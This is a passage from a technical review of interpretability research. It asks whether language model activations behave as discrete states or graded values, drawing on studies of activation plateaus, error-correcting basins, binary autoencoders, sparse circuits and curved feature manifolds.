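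They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, and did not explain why. This exception may not apply to the whole Gemma family, since a 2026 study used a different test and found stable regions in Gemma-2-9B.

### How the boundaries sharpen from layer to layer

In *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) repeated the mixing experiment in GPT-2 Large and recorded the result at every layer. Each layer made the flat parts slightly flatter and the jump slightly steeper. Sharpness depended mainly on how many layers there were between where they inserted the mixture and where they measured its effect.

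To find the cause, they froze the output of either the attention blocks or the MLPs at its average over the whole mixture. Freezing attention made little difference, but freezing the MLPs eliminated the flat areas. Sharp softmax choices therefore do not explain the stable regions in this model. Gates changed sign only moderately more densely at the boundary than elsewhere, so some of the flips that Janiak and colleagues counted probably occur within regions. Some prompt pairs showed no flat areas at all.

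Gradual steps can produce a sharp boundary. Suppose $x$ is the position between two activations, from 0 to 1, and each layer replaces it with $3x^2 - 2x^3$. This pulls values below 0.5 towards 0 and values above 0.5 towards 1.

| Starting position | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.005 |
| 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

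After four layers, a starting value of 0.30 has nearly become 0, but a starting value of 0.45 is still intermediate. The recurrent parity network corrects errors similarly, but it applies the same function at every time step and can do so indefinitely. A transformer has a fixed number of layers. An activation in it can look discrete when measured at the end of the network, even though a component that reads the residual stream one layer later still receives a graded value.

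### Whether feature directions stand out

Interference mixes small amounts of many features, so a network that corrects it should respond more strongly to a push along one feature direction than to an equally strong push along a mixture of two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction, mainly in Gemma-2-9B, in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*.

They rotated the residual stream vector at layer 2 towards a chosen direction and measured how far the vector at the second-to-last layer moved. For each direction, they recorded the angle at which the median distance over 30 short texts crossed a threshold. They obtained likely feature directions, called contrastive directions, by subtracting the average activations for one set of prompts from those for a matched set, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" for gender.

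Take the directions for wealth and gender, and rescale them so that a push of length 1 along either one alone just reaches the threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim assume that a push with component $u$ along wealth and $v$ along gender reaches it when

$$|u|^p + |v|^p = 1$$

The exponent $p$ measures how much larger a push must be when it is split between the two directions. In an even split, $u$ and $v$ are both $2^{-1/p}$, so by Pythagoras' theorem the push has length $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$.

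| $p$ | Component along each direction | Length of the whole push |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 2.3 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 1.12 |
| infinite | 1 | 1.41 |

If $p$ is 2, a push of a given length has the same effect in either direction or any mixture of the two. If $p$ is infinite, each direction has its own threshold, and a push has no effect until one component reaches 1. Feature-specific error correction requires a $p$ above 2, because superposition involves more features than dimensions, and a response with $p = 2$ is a quadratic function of the push, which can't single out that many directions.

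The fitted value for wealth and gender was 2.40. The next table gives the results for all pairs in Gemma-2-9B. MELBO directions come from a search for the directions with the largest effect on later layers, and principal components are the directions in which activations vary most. Random differences are average differences between unrelated texts.

| Type of direction | Mean $p$ | 95% interval for the mean | Median $p$ |
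|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

The random differences are the most important comparison, because they have the statistics of real activations but no shared concept. Heimersheim and Mendel reported in 2024 that GPT-2 was especially sensitive to pushes towards other real activations, but Heimersheim later suspected that their choice of baseline explained much of this. With the better baseline, the contrastive directions still stood out, including in five other models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. The result for MELBO directions is less certain, because its interval overlaps those of the baselines.

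The effect is small. With $p$ at 2.3, an even mixture has to be 5% longer than a push along one direction, compared with 41% if every feature had an independent threshold. The true exponent may be higher if the contrastive directions only approximate the model's features. In a small error-correcting network with known on/off features, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4 along the true directions, but between 2.3 and 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. The method can therefore detect error correction of on/off features, but this result doesn't establish that the features of language models are on/off.

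Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim offer other interpretations. The flat areas may reflect a general robustness that the model learned, but the preference for certain directions would then still need an explanation. Alternatively, real activations may lie near a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, and later layers may return activations that stray slightly from this surface. Such a network would correct errors without rounding activations to discrete states, because it could leave their position along the surface unchanged.

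The exponent $p$ alone also does not reliably identify features. A search for directions with a high $p$ found some that did not otherwise behave like features. Ferreira da Silva later applied the test in Qwen3.6-27B to directions from J-lens, an Anthropic method that assigns a direction to each token, and the test did not distinguish them from other directions. Because J-lens had otherwise performed well, he lowered his confidence in both methods.

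### Basins around real activations

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, examined how layers stretch and compress activation space. They draw a circle around the origin that passes through a real activation $x$, so that every point on it has the same length as $x$:

$$\gamma(\theta) = \|x\|\,(\hat{x}\cos\theta + u\sin\theta)$$

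Here $\hat{x}$ is $x$ scaled to length 1, and $u$ is a perpendicular direction of length 1. They send the whole circle through several layers and measure how fast the output moves as the angle $\theta$ changes. Where the output moves slowly, in areas they call basins, the layers bring nearby activations closer together relative to other parts of the circle. Where it moves fast, the layers push activations apart.

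They drew circles through pairs of real activations from Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. Each activation typically lay in its own basin, with a barrier of fast movement between the two basins. For comparison, they made synthetic activations, either by shuffling each coordinate separately among real activations or by drawing random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Pairs of synthetic activations generally shared one basin. A randomly chosen real pair had a higher barrier than a randomly chosen synthetic pair 94% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the model and the type of synthetic activation.

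The barriers therefore depend on more than the overall statistics of activations. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built activations by combining plausible sparse autoencoder latents and found that these also lacked the flat areas around real activations. Either the combinations were unrealistic, or the autoencoder's dictionary leaves out something that makes real activations stable.

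Finlayson and colleagues also found signs that layers move synthetic activations towards more natural regions. Real activations usually grow in length from layer to layer, while synthetic ones tended to shrink at first and then gradually approached the normal growth rate. In some experiments they isolated the MLPs by removing all context except a start marker, so the results may not fully carry over to ordinary text.

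Steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's activations to change its behavior, provides a more practical test of the basins. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, moving the activation of only the first token of a reply into a refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request. In Llama 3.1 8B, English, Chinese and Greek activations fell into three separate basins, and the English basin was the largest.

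Finlayson and colleagues then steered English text towards Chinese, choosing a strength for each token that put the activation at the slowest point of the neighboring basin. The table shows how often the model's most likely next token was Chinese. The last row gives the result of choosing the best strength for each token with knowledge of the outcome.

| Choice of steering strength | Wikipedia text | Other web text |
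|---|---|---|
| Fixed, not tuned | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Aimed at the basin | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Best possible for each token | 79.1% | 82.4% |

Aiming at the basin helped by one percentage point on Wikipedia and three on other text, so the basins are somewhat relevant to the model's behavior. The gap between the basin row and the last row shows that the basins' slowest points are often not the best targets. If every position in the Chinese basin worked equally well, and the method always found that basin, the two rows would be the same.

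### A boundary on the number line

People hear a gradual change from one speech sound to another as a sudden switch, and they distinguish sounds on opposite sides of the switch more easily than equally different sounds on the same side. Psychologists call this categorical perception. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) looked for a similar effect with numbers, which have a natural order and equal steps. The tests covered the boundaries between one-digit and two-digit numbers and between two-digit and three-digit numbers.

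He put the numbers from 4 to 20 into short sentences, recorded the internal vectors of six models and measured the distance between the vectors for every pair of numbers. He compared two formulas for this distance. The continuous one uses the difference between the two numbers' logarithms, so 8 and 9 are 0.12 apart and 9 and 10 are 0.11 apart. The other adds 1 when the numbers have different digit counts, so 8 and 9 are still 0.12 apart but 9 and 10 are 1.11 apart.

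The formula with the added step ranked the distances better at every one of the middle layers chosen for the main analysis, in all six models. The same happened around 100, where the improvement was 4 to 13 times as large. Cacioli also ran several controls:

- With an artificial boundary at 15, the continuous formula fit better. At 150, the step improved the fit only slightly.
- For temperatures on either side of the boundary between hot and cold, the continuous formula fit better.
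- Invented words such as "glorp" and "blicket" showed no clear step when they had no order. When the prompt gave them an order, a step appeared, but it was much smaller than the one for real numbers.

Cacioli concludes that the format of the numbers produces the boundary. Llama makes this less clear because it receives "9" and "10" as single tokens, which don't directly show how many digits each number has. It must have learned the difference from how people use these numbers in text. The temperature test also covers only one boundary in meaning, and that boundary is vague.

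The step adds to a continuous scale, which remains visible. Around 10, the continuous formula alone reached rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.93 with the measured distances at its best layer, and including the step raised the correlation by 0.02 to 0.09 on average. Around 100, the continuous formula fit much worse, and the step accounted for more of the pattern.

The boundary also has little effect where it is clearest. Cacioli tested this in only one model, from the Llama family. When Cacioli pushed activations across the boundary at layer 5, the model's confidence about which of two numbers was larger changed by 0.62. At layer 16, where the boundary was much more distinct, confidence changed by 0.02.

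### From flat response to discrete computation

Stable regions can be treated as the states of a discrete machine only if the network's response is flat along feature directions as well as random ones, the regions are few enough to name, and the network does not use an activation's position within its region.

Flatness along random directions is poor evidence about individual features. In GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a dot product of about 0.036 with any given feature direction. Rotating an activation 40 degrees towards a random direction therefore changes that feature's measured strength by about 2% of the activation's length. The rotation also shrinks the component along the original activation to 77% of its former size, which scales all features equally. A network that used the exact ratios between feature strengths could still respond weakly to both changes.

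At every angle, Gemma-2-9B responded more strongly to pushes along the wealth and gender directions than to pushes along random ones, but very small pushes still had little effect. This is expected if the model is insensitive to traces of a feature. For a feature to be switch-like, the model would also have to be insensitive to differences between moderate and strong values. The pushes started from arbitrary short texts, so they mainly tested what happens when a feature begins to appear.

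Other experiments do find that later layers reduce changes along meaningful directions. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that when a vector for a concept was added to the residual stream, its strength decayed exponentially over the following layers. The layers could have been correcting the vector as an error, or they could have used the concept and then represented it in another direction. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that layers partly counteract the output of the layer before them in five of seven major families of open models. The paper suggests that layers add several candidate features and later layers remove the unsuitable ones. This process could select features without rounding the strengths of those that remain.

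The number of regions depends on how much change in the output we ignore. Nonaka (2026), in *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks*, defines the region around an activation $a$ as the connected set of points, including $a$, whose outputs lie within a distance $r$ of the output for $a$. He proves that increasing $r$ can only enlarge the region. With a large enough $r$, all activations belong to one region, and with a tiny $r$, almost every activation has its own. A count would mean more if it stayed the same over a wide range of $r$.

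The barriers that Finlayson and colleagues measured suggest that there are many regions. They set the barrier to zero when two activations shared a basin. In OLMo, real pairs had higher barriers than shuffled ones 99.6% of the time, counting ties as half, so at most about one of the 128 real pairs can have shared a basin. If all basins were equally common, this would suggest roughly a hundred or more basins, although a sample this small is also consistent with a few dozen. However, a barrier along one circle doesn't prove that two basins are separate, because a path outside the circle might go around it.

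A large number of regions could still have a simple description if a few on/off features produced them. Thirty independent features would give about a billion combinations, and each could be described by listing the features that are on. The evidence for such features is mixed. *In search of natural features* (2026) describes a score for how much more strongly an MLP in GPT-2 Small amplifies large values along a direction than small ones, as a noise gate does. SAE latents scored higher than ordinary activations. But a search for the highest-scoring directions, started from over 100,000 tokens, always ended at one of the same four, which corresponded roughly to "the", spaces, word continuations and abstract nouns. None was an SAE latent. The results are preliminary, and the number of directions varied somewhat with the details of the score.

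The evidence is weakest on whether models use an activation's position within a region. In Cacioli's study, four of the six models were right at least 99.9% of the time when asked which of two numbers was larger, including pairs with the same number of digits. These models must therefore use differences within each category. Finlayson and colleagues also expect a more complicated picture for very similar activations, such as those for the same token in slightly different contexts, which may lie on a continuous surface.

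The mixing experiments can miss such differences because they measure the output only at the position where the researchers changed the activation. Attention heads at later positions can read that position's vector in the middle layers, before the remaining layers have reduced these differences. A detail that doesn't affect the next token might affect one twenty tokens later, and Shai and colleagues' transformer did represent details that mattered only for later tokens. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would replace each activation with a fixed representative of its region and measure how much the model's predictions worsen over all the text that follows.

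## Switch-like and graded features

The experiments on stable regions did not determine whether models use an activation's exact value within its region. Single neurons and SAE latents are easier to test, because researchers can round an activation to one of two values or remove it only when it falls in a certain range.

### Small units for grammar

English grammar is a natural place to look for switch-like features because it has no form between "is" and "are". In *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, Boleda (2025) reviews evidence that language models handle much of grammar in a near-discrete way. In an older translation model, changing one neuron's activation switched the French translation of "supported" from past to present tense. A neuron in the language model RoBERTa responds to verbs in the simple past. In BERT, one attention head links possessives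 such as "its" to the noun they belong to, even when five tokens separate them.

Boleda calls behavior near-discrete when a small part of the network plays an interpretable, causal role in handling a single piece of linguistic information. This definition concerns how small and specialized the part is, not whether its activation takes only two values, so it is closer to a discrete inventory than to a set of switches. The translation experiment doesn't show whether the neuron is switch-like or graded, because a French verb has to be in one tense or another. If changing the neuron's activation changes the tense at all, the translation must flip at some point in either case. To distinguish the two, one could record the probability of each tense at many activation values and compare the flipping point with the values the neuron takes on real text.

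Even small parts of a network are often not specialized. Boleda cites an inspection of GPT-2 Small in which about 90% of the attention heads responded to several unrelated things. In a well-known circuit that predicts a name, other heads partly took over the copying when researchers ablated the heads that normally copy the name.

### Strong and weak activations of a latent

Researchers usually name an SAE latent after the texts that activate it most strongly. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Nearly all of one latent's strongest activations were on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while its weaker ones were also on references to other bridges, monuments and nearby tourist attractions. For this latent and three others with straightforward meanings, a second model rated how well about 1,000 activating texts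 fit the label. The texts with strong activations all fit well.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that such labels give a false sense of security. It estimates, by eye from the published graph, that the bridge label fits fewer than 10% of the latent's activations. A reply to the post points out that removing weak activations harms the model's predictions less than removing strong ones, and suggests weighting each activation by its strength. For example, if 80 of 1,000 activations have a strength of 10 and concern the bridge, while the other 920 have a strength of 1 and do not, weighting raises the share that fits the label from 8% to 47%.

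Weak activations may be interference. If the direction for another famous bridge has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the Golden Gate direction, text that strongly activates that bridge's direction also weakly activates the Golden Gate latent. Alternatively, the model may represent how closely a text relates to the Golden Gate Bridge, which would make the feature graded. Removing weak activations harms predictions, but that is consistent with both explanations. A weak Golden Gate activation may supply part of the vector for a bridge that has no latent of its own, in which case removing it would harm predictions even if the model never uses the strength of the Golden Gate feature.

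### Ranges of activation within one neuron

If the size of an activation carries information, different sizes may correspond to different concepts. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) tested this on individual neurons (entries of the hidden vectors) in BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, using texts with labels such as "sports" or "business". Many neurons were important for several labels. For example, the 30% of GPT-2 neurons most active for one class of movie review overlapped by more than 60% with the 30% most active for the other class. Two random sets of that size would overlap by 30%.

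For each label, a neuron's activations formed roughly a bell curve. The curves for different labels had different centers and limited overlap in the most active neurons, but overlapped more in less active ones. The content of the texts also changed gradually with activation. For one Llama neuron, science and technology stories near the center of that label's range were about microprocessors, while those near the upper end mixed technology with business, such as stories about subscription plans for wireless internet.

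Haider and colleagues then compared two ways of suppressing a label. Whole-neuron masking always sets the chosen neurons to zero. Range masking sets a neuron to zero only when its activation falls within

$$[\mu - 2.5\sigma,\ \mu + 2.5\sigma]$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activations for that label. They masked 50% of the neurons in GPT-2's second-to-last layer and 30% in Llama's. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points, for the label they were suppressing and for the other labels.

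| Model and texts | Suppressed label, whole neurons | Suppressed label, ranges | Other labels, whole neurons | Other labels, ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia entries | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia entries | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Range masking also damaged Llama's general predictions less than whole-neuron masking did. With the news labels, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.0 to 8.0 under range masking and to 12.8 under whole-neuron masking.

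The range covers nearly 99% of a bell curve, so the two methods do nearly the same thing on texts with the suppressed label, and the first two columns of results are almost bound to be close. On other texts, range masking changes fewer activations. This may account for some of its advantage, and zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen activations on those texts would show how much.

The large losses in Llama suggest that its ranges overlap heavily, so that its neurons neither act as switches nor have a distinct range of activations for each label. Suppose the activations for two labels follow bell curves of equal width with centers $2\sigma$ apart. The range for one label then contains 69% of the other's activations. With centers $3\sigma$ apart, it still contains 31%, and the centers would have to be about $4.8\sigma$ apart to bring this below 1%.

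SAE latents gave a similar result. With a dictionary of about 65,000 latents, masking whole latents and masking only activation ranges reduced confidence in the suppressed label almost equally. But masking whole latents lowered accuracy on the other labels by 17.5 points and raised perplexity by 6.2, while masking ranges lowered that accuracy by 9.8 points and raised perplexity by 0.3.

### Latents that can only be 0 or 1

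Another approach is to build an autoencoder that has no graded strengths and measure what it loses. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) did this in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* with two small language models, SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-1.7B. They worked mainly with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. Their binary version sets the $k$ most active latents to 1 and the rest to 0.

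Researchers trained binary transcoders, whose latents are either on or off, hoping to remove the weak activations that make ordinary latents hard to interpret. One ordinary latent, for example, fired inside documentation strings in Python code in the top 70% of its activation range, but at lower activations it fired in all sorts of text. Binary transcoders raised the smaller model's prediction error more than ordinary ones did when inserted into it. Activation strengths therefore carry information that the model uses, or at least information that a binary code of the same size fails to preserve.

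The average binary latent was easier to interpret than the average ordinary one, but when Quirke and colleagues weighted latents by how often they fired, binary ones were often less interpretable. In one layer of the smaller model, the most frequent binary latent fired on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning, whereas no ordinary latent fired on more than a tenth. The researchers suspect that information from weak activations had moved into the frequent latents. They advise against binary latents for most purposes and suggest mixing binary and continuous ones.

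This could happen because a binary latent adds the same vector every time it fires, so it takes several latents to express different strengths. For example, three latents that add 1, 2 and 4 units in the same direction can produce every whole-number strength from 0 to 7. The one-unit latent then fires for strengths 1, 3, 5 and 7, which have nothing in common except that they are odd. It fires often and has no meaning by itself, although the strength that the three latents encode together may be easy to interpret.

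The evidence on interpretability is mixed, though. In a single run on the larger model, binary latents scored higher even after weighting by frequency (0.80 against 0.66 on one measure).

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* uses groups of bits to recover some of the precision that on/off values lose. In layer 11 of Llama 3.2-1B, its reconstruction error was 0.0110 with one bit per decoded value, 0.0077 with two and 0.0066 with four. The second bit accounted for three quarters of the total improvement, so recording a feature's strength even roughly seems to recover much of the lost precision. According to the paper, inherently continuous attributes, such as the red, green and blue levels of a color, should also split into several binary latents.

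The paper reports no significant difference in reconstruction error between its one-bit autoencoder and ordinary SAEs, but the difference depends on the type of SAE. In layer 14, the error was 0.04 for the one-bit autoencoder, 0.03 for a top-k SAE, which keeps only the $k$ strongest latents, and 0.00003 for a standard ReLU SAE. In a separate compression test that stored only the unusual bits, cosine similarities between original and reconstructed vectors ranged from 0.68 to 0.86, or angles of roughly 47 to 31 degrees.

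### A transformer with few connections

All these experiments either add an autoencoder to a model or study neurons whose many connections are hard to follow. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary, dense models of similar ability, but researchers can trace which inputs each part uses and where its output goes.

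Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of nodes, that could do the task when every other node was fixed at its average over the training data. A node is a single neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one channel that a layer reads from or writes to in the residual stream. The circuit's loss on the task had to be at most 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.86 for the right answer. At equal loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar overall performance.

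One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections:

- An early MLP computes two numbers at the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
- A later attention head uses the first number as a key, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
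- The head copies the second number to the last token, where its sign determines the closing mark.

The logical description "find the opening mark and copy its type" works well here. Suppose the type is +1 or −1, the opening mark's attention score is 8 higher than every other token's, and the other tokens contribute nothing. The head's output is then ±0.98 in a context of 50 tokens and ±0.92 in a context of 250. Its sign is correct in both cases, so the description loses little by ignoring the output's size.

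Even so, two values are enough only within the task. In ordinary code, the node that carries the head's output has three states, although Gao and colleagues picked it as an unusually clean example. It is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero outside strings.

Researchers trained linear maps between the activations of a sparse model and those of a dense one. They moved a quote-type channel in the sparse model from its double-quote value towards its single-quote value, then used the maps to make the corresponding change in the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quotation mark rose steeply.

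### A step function at every node

Gao and colleagues also tested directly whether their circuits could work with on/off values. They gave every node in a circuit two allowed values and replaced its activation $x$ with whichever was nearer. The result is a step function that jumps from the lower value to the higher one halfway between them.

To choose starting values, they tried splitting each node's observed range a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up, took the average activation on each side, and kept the split that did the least harm. Training then gradually changed each node's response from the identity function, which leaves $x$ unchanged, to the step function.

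This tests whether two values per node can replace the original activations, and it is demanding because it rounds all the nodes at once. Fixing each of the circuit's nodes at a single value, its average, while leaving the rest of the model intact severely harms performance, so variation in the nodes' values does matter in the circuits that survive rounding. But the rounding test measures loss only on the circuit's own task, with the rest of the network fixed.

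Circuits for many tasks still worked after rounding, but others did not, and Gao and colleagues describe the measurements as very noisy. Circuits from larger models tended to be easier to round when the number of nonzero weights was held constant. Allowing more nonzero weights in a model of fixed size also made rounding easier, but it made the circuits larger. A smaller circuit is therefore not necessarily more discrete. One possible reason is that a larger circuit can spread a graded quantity over several nodes, each of which needs only two values.

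Some nodes that seemed hard to round were still easy to understand. One had three distinct values, for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list. Others were attention keys that grew steadily through the context, so that heads attended more to recent tokens. Suppose such a key adds 0.05 to the attention score per token, and a program assigns a variable at token 40 and reassigns it at token 160. The later assignment gets a score 6 higher and about 400 times as much attention, so the head retrieves the current value. If the key could take only two values, "early" and "late", two assignments in the same half of the context would get the same score, and the head would mix the old value with the new one.

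Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, also found graded keys in a replication on simple English stories. One circuit recognizes questions partly by telling "do you" from "you do". An attention head gives "do" a positive value and "you" a negative one, and its keys give earlier tokens more weight. If the values are +1 and −1, and the first word gets an attention weight of 0.6 and the second 0.4, "do you" produces +0.2 and "you do" produces −0.2. With equal weights, both would produce 0, and the output would not distinguish the two orders. The keys decreased only roughly with position, so Drori suspected that this explanation was incomplete.

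Drori's main result is that a pruned circuit may work differently from the model it came from, so the rounding test's results may not apply to the full model. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate on a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. In another circuit, a node was negative on female names, but in the full model the same node was positive on male names.

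Some circuits also gave different answers from the full model. Drori pruned a model on sentences in which one person acts on another of the opposite gender, and the task is to predict "him" or "her". When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many circuits gave it a probability near 0. A circuit that always chose the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's would produce this result.

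Drori set the removed nodes to zero instead of to their average values, so the problem may be less severe in the original study. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing, which includes swapping activations that an explanation treats as equivalent. Even if a pruned circuit still works when its nodes have only two values, the same may not be true of those nodes in the full model.

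### A circuit that counts brackets

One of the circuits that Gao and colleagues examined by hand decides whether a list in Python should end with one closing bracket or two. A flat list such as `[1, 2, 3` needs one, while a nested list such as `[[1, 2, 3` needs two. A programmer might keep a counter that goes up at each opening bracket and down at each closing one. The transformer uses an average:

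1. The embedding of each opening bracket activates a bracket detector.
2. An attention head with nearly equal scores for all tokens averages the detector over the context. It writes the result to one channel of the residual stream, which serves as the list's depth.
3. A second head uses this depth as its query. If the depth is large enough, the head attends to the text and writes a signal for two closing brackets. Otherwise, nearly all its attention goes to a sink, which here is a learned constant in the softmax formula, and it writes almost nothing.

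The detector is discrete because a token either is an opening bracket or is not. If it outputs 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, then with $b$ opening brackets among $n$ tokens the depth channel contains

$$d = \frac{b}{n}$$

which can take many values. The second head then turns this graded number into something close to a yes or no. As an invented example, let the share of its attention that does not go to the sink be

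$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(200d - 15)}}$$

This equals one half when $d$ is 0.075, so 0.075 is the threshold.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Depth $d$ | Attention $w$ | Closing brackets predicted | Closing brackets needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.007 | 1 | 1 |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.993 | 2 | 2 |
| Long nested list | 2 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.00002 | 1 | 2 |
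| Flat list after a comment with an unmatched bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.993 | 2 | 1 |

On the first two rows, the circuit matches the rule "if the list is nested, close two brackets". That rule ignores the length of the list, so it doesn't predict the failure in the third row, but the formula $d = b/n$ does. With these numbers, the formula predicts that a nested list whose first row is still open gets the right ending if it has up to 26 tokens and the wrong one if it has 27 or more.

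Gao and colleagues confirmed both kinds of failure. They made the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it. As they made nested lists longer, the value in the depth channel shrank and the model began to close the lists with a single bracket. This happened in the full model as well as the pruned circuit, so Drori's objection is much weaker here.

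Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. They may also average over the context, but the mistake alone doesn't prove it. Attention that is sharp in short contexts can spread out in longer ones, so a dense model that picks out individual brackets in short lists might fail in a similar way on long ones.

In the invented example, the depth channel would pass a two-value rounding test. Rounding every depth below 0.075 to 0.05 and every depth above it to 0.10 leaves all four predictions unchanged, including the wrong ones. Labeling the two values "flat" and "nested" would still be a mistake, because a long nested list falls on the flat side. A rounding test can show that later layers use an activation as a switch, but a researcher also has to check which inputs turn the switch on.

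The size of the depth signal also matters when simplifying the circuit. A later attention layer normally amplifies the signal, and Gao and colleagues removed that layer's contribution by hand and scaled up the earlier layer's to compensate. To check this, they replaced the later contribution with a linear function of the earlier one, which raised the full model's loss by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the later contribution to zero. The exact scaling factor would hardly matter in a circuit that used only the sign of a signal. But in the example, doubling the depth signal for a flat list of 20 tokens would raise it from 0.05 to 0.10, and the circuit would close the list with two brackets.

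## Continuous variables stored on curves

The bracket circuit stores its depth signal in one channel. Larger models often spread a quantity over several dimensions, so that the activation moves along a curve, or *manifold*, as the quantity changes. An SAE trained on the same activations may produce separate latents, so one representation can look continuous or discrete depending on the method.

### Weekdays on a circle

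Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. If the days are evenly spaced and Monday is day 0, day $k$ has the coordinates

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

Engels and colleagues call such a feature *irreducible* if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into parts that vary independently or into parts that never occur together. For example, latitude and longitude might vary independently, and different breeds of dog might never occur together. The circle doesn't split in either way, because the second coordinate must be 0 when the first is 1, and both are nonzero for most days.

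An SAE could represent the circle with two latents that are both active for every day. But its training penalizes active latents, so it does better with many latents around the circle, perhaps one for each day. A researcher inspecting these latents one at a time would see seven seemingly unrelated features. Engels and colleagues recovered the circles by grouping latents that point in similar directions. Their interventions indicated that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles in arithmetic with days and months.

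Seven points are too few to show whether the space between them means anything. A character count can take many more values, and Anthropic researchers have traced how one model computes and uses it.

### Counting the characters in a line

Some text breaks its lines at a fixed width, such as 50 characters. To predict where a line ends, a model needs the number of characters already in the line, the line width and the length of the next word. Its input consists only of tokens, which aren't labeled with their lengths. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

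Attention heads in the first layer begin the character count. One head attends to the previous line break for about four tokens and then spreads its attention over the last four to eight tokens. Tokens average about four characters, so full attention to the line break indicates a count of about 16, and no attention to it indicates about 48 or more. The head adjusts its estimate if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average. Other heads make the same switch at other distances. Each head's output moves almost along a straight line, but the lines point in different directions, so the sum of the outputs follows a curve. Five heads in the first layer accounted for 93% of the variation in the true count, and 11 heads in the first two layers accounted for 97%.

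A linear regression on the residual stream recovered the count even better, explaining 98.5% of the variation. A regression can also recover a count from a curve that keeps moving in one overall direction, so this result doesn't establish that the model stores the count along a straight line. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance among these averages.

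The researchers first noticed the character count through ten latents, each active over a range of positions in the line. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges were wider further along the line. At most positions two latents were active, and their relative strengths showed where the position lay between them. Together, the ten latents reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks.

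These latents aren't on/off switches. If two neighboring latents are active at every position, ten latents produce only nine on/off patterns, which divide 150 characters into stretches of about 17. That is too coarse to tell whether a ten-character word fits.

### Comparing the count with the line width

A second curve represents the line width, which the model measures at earlier line breaks. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call *boundary heads* compare the two curves by rotating one against the other.

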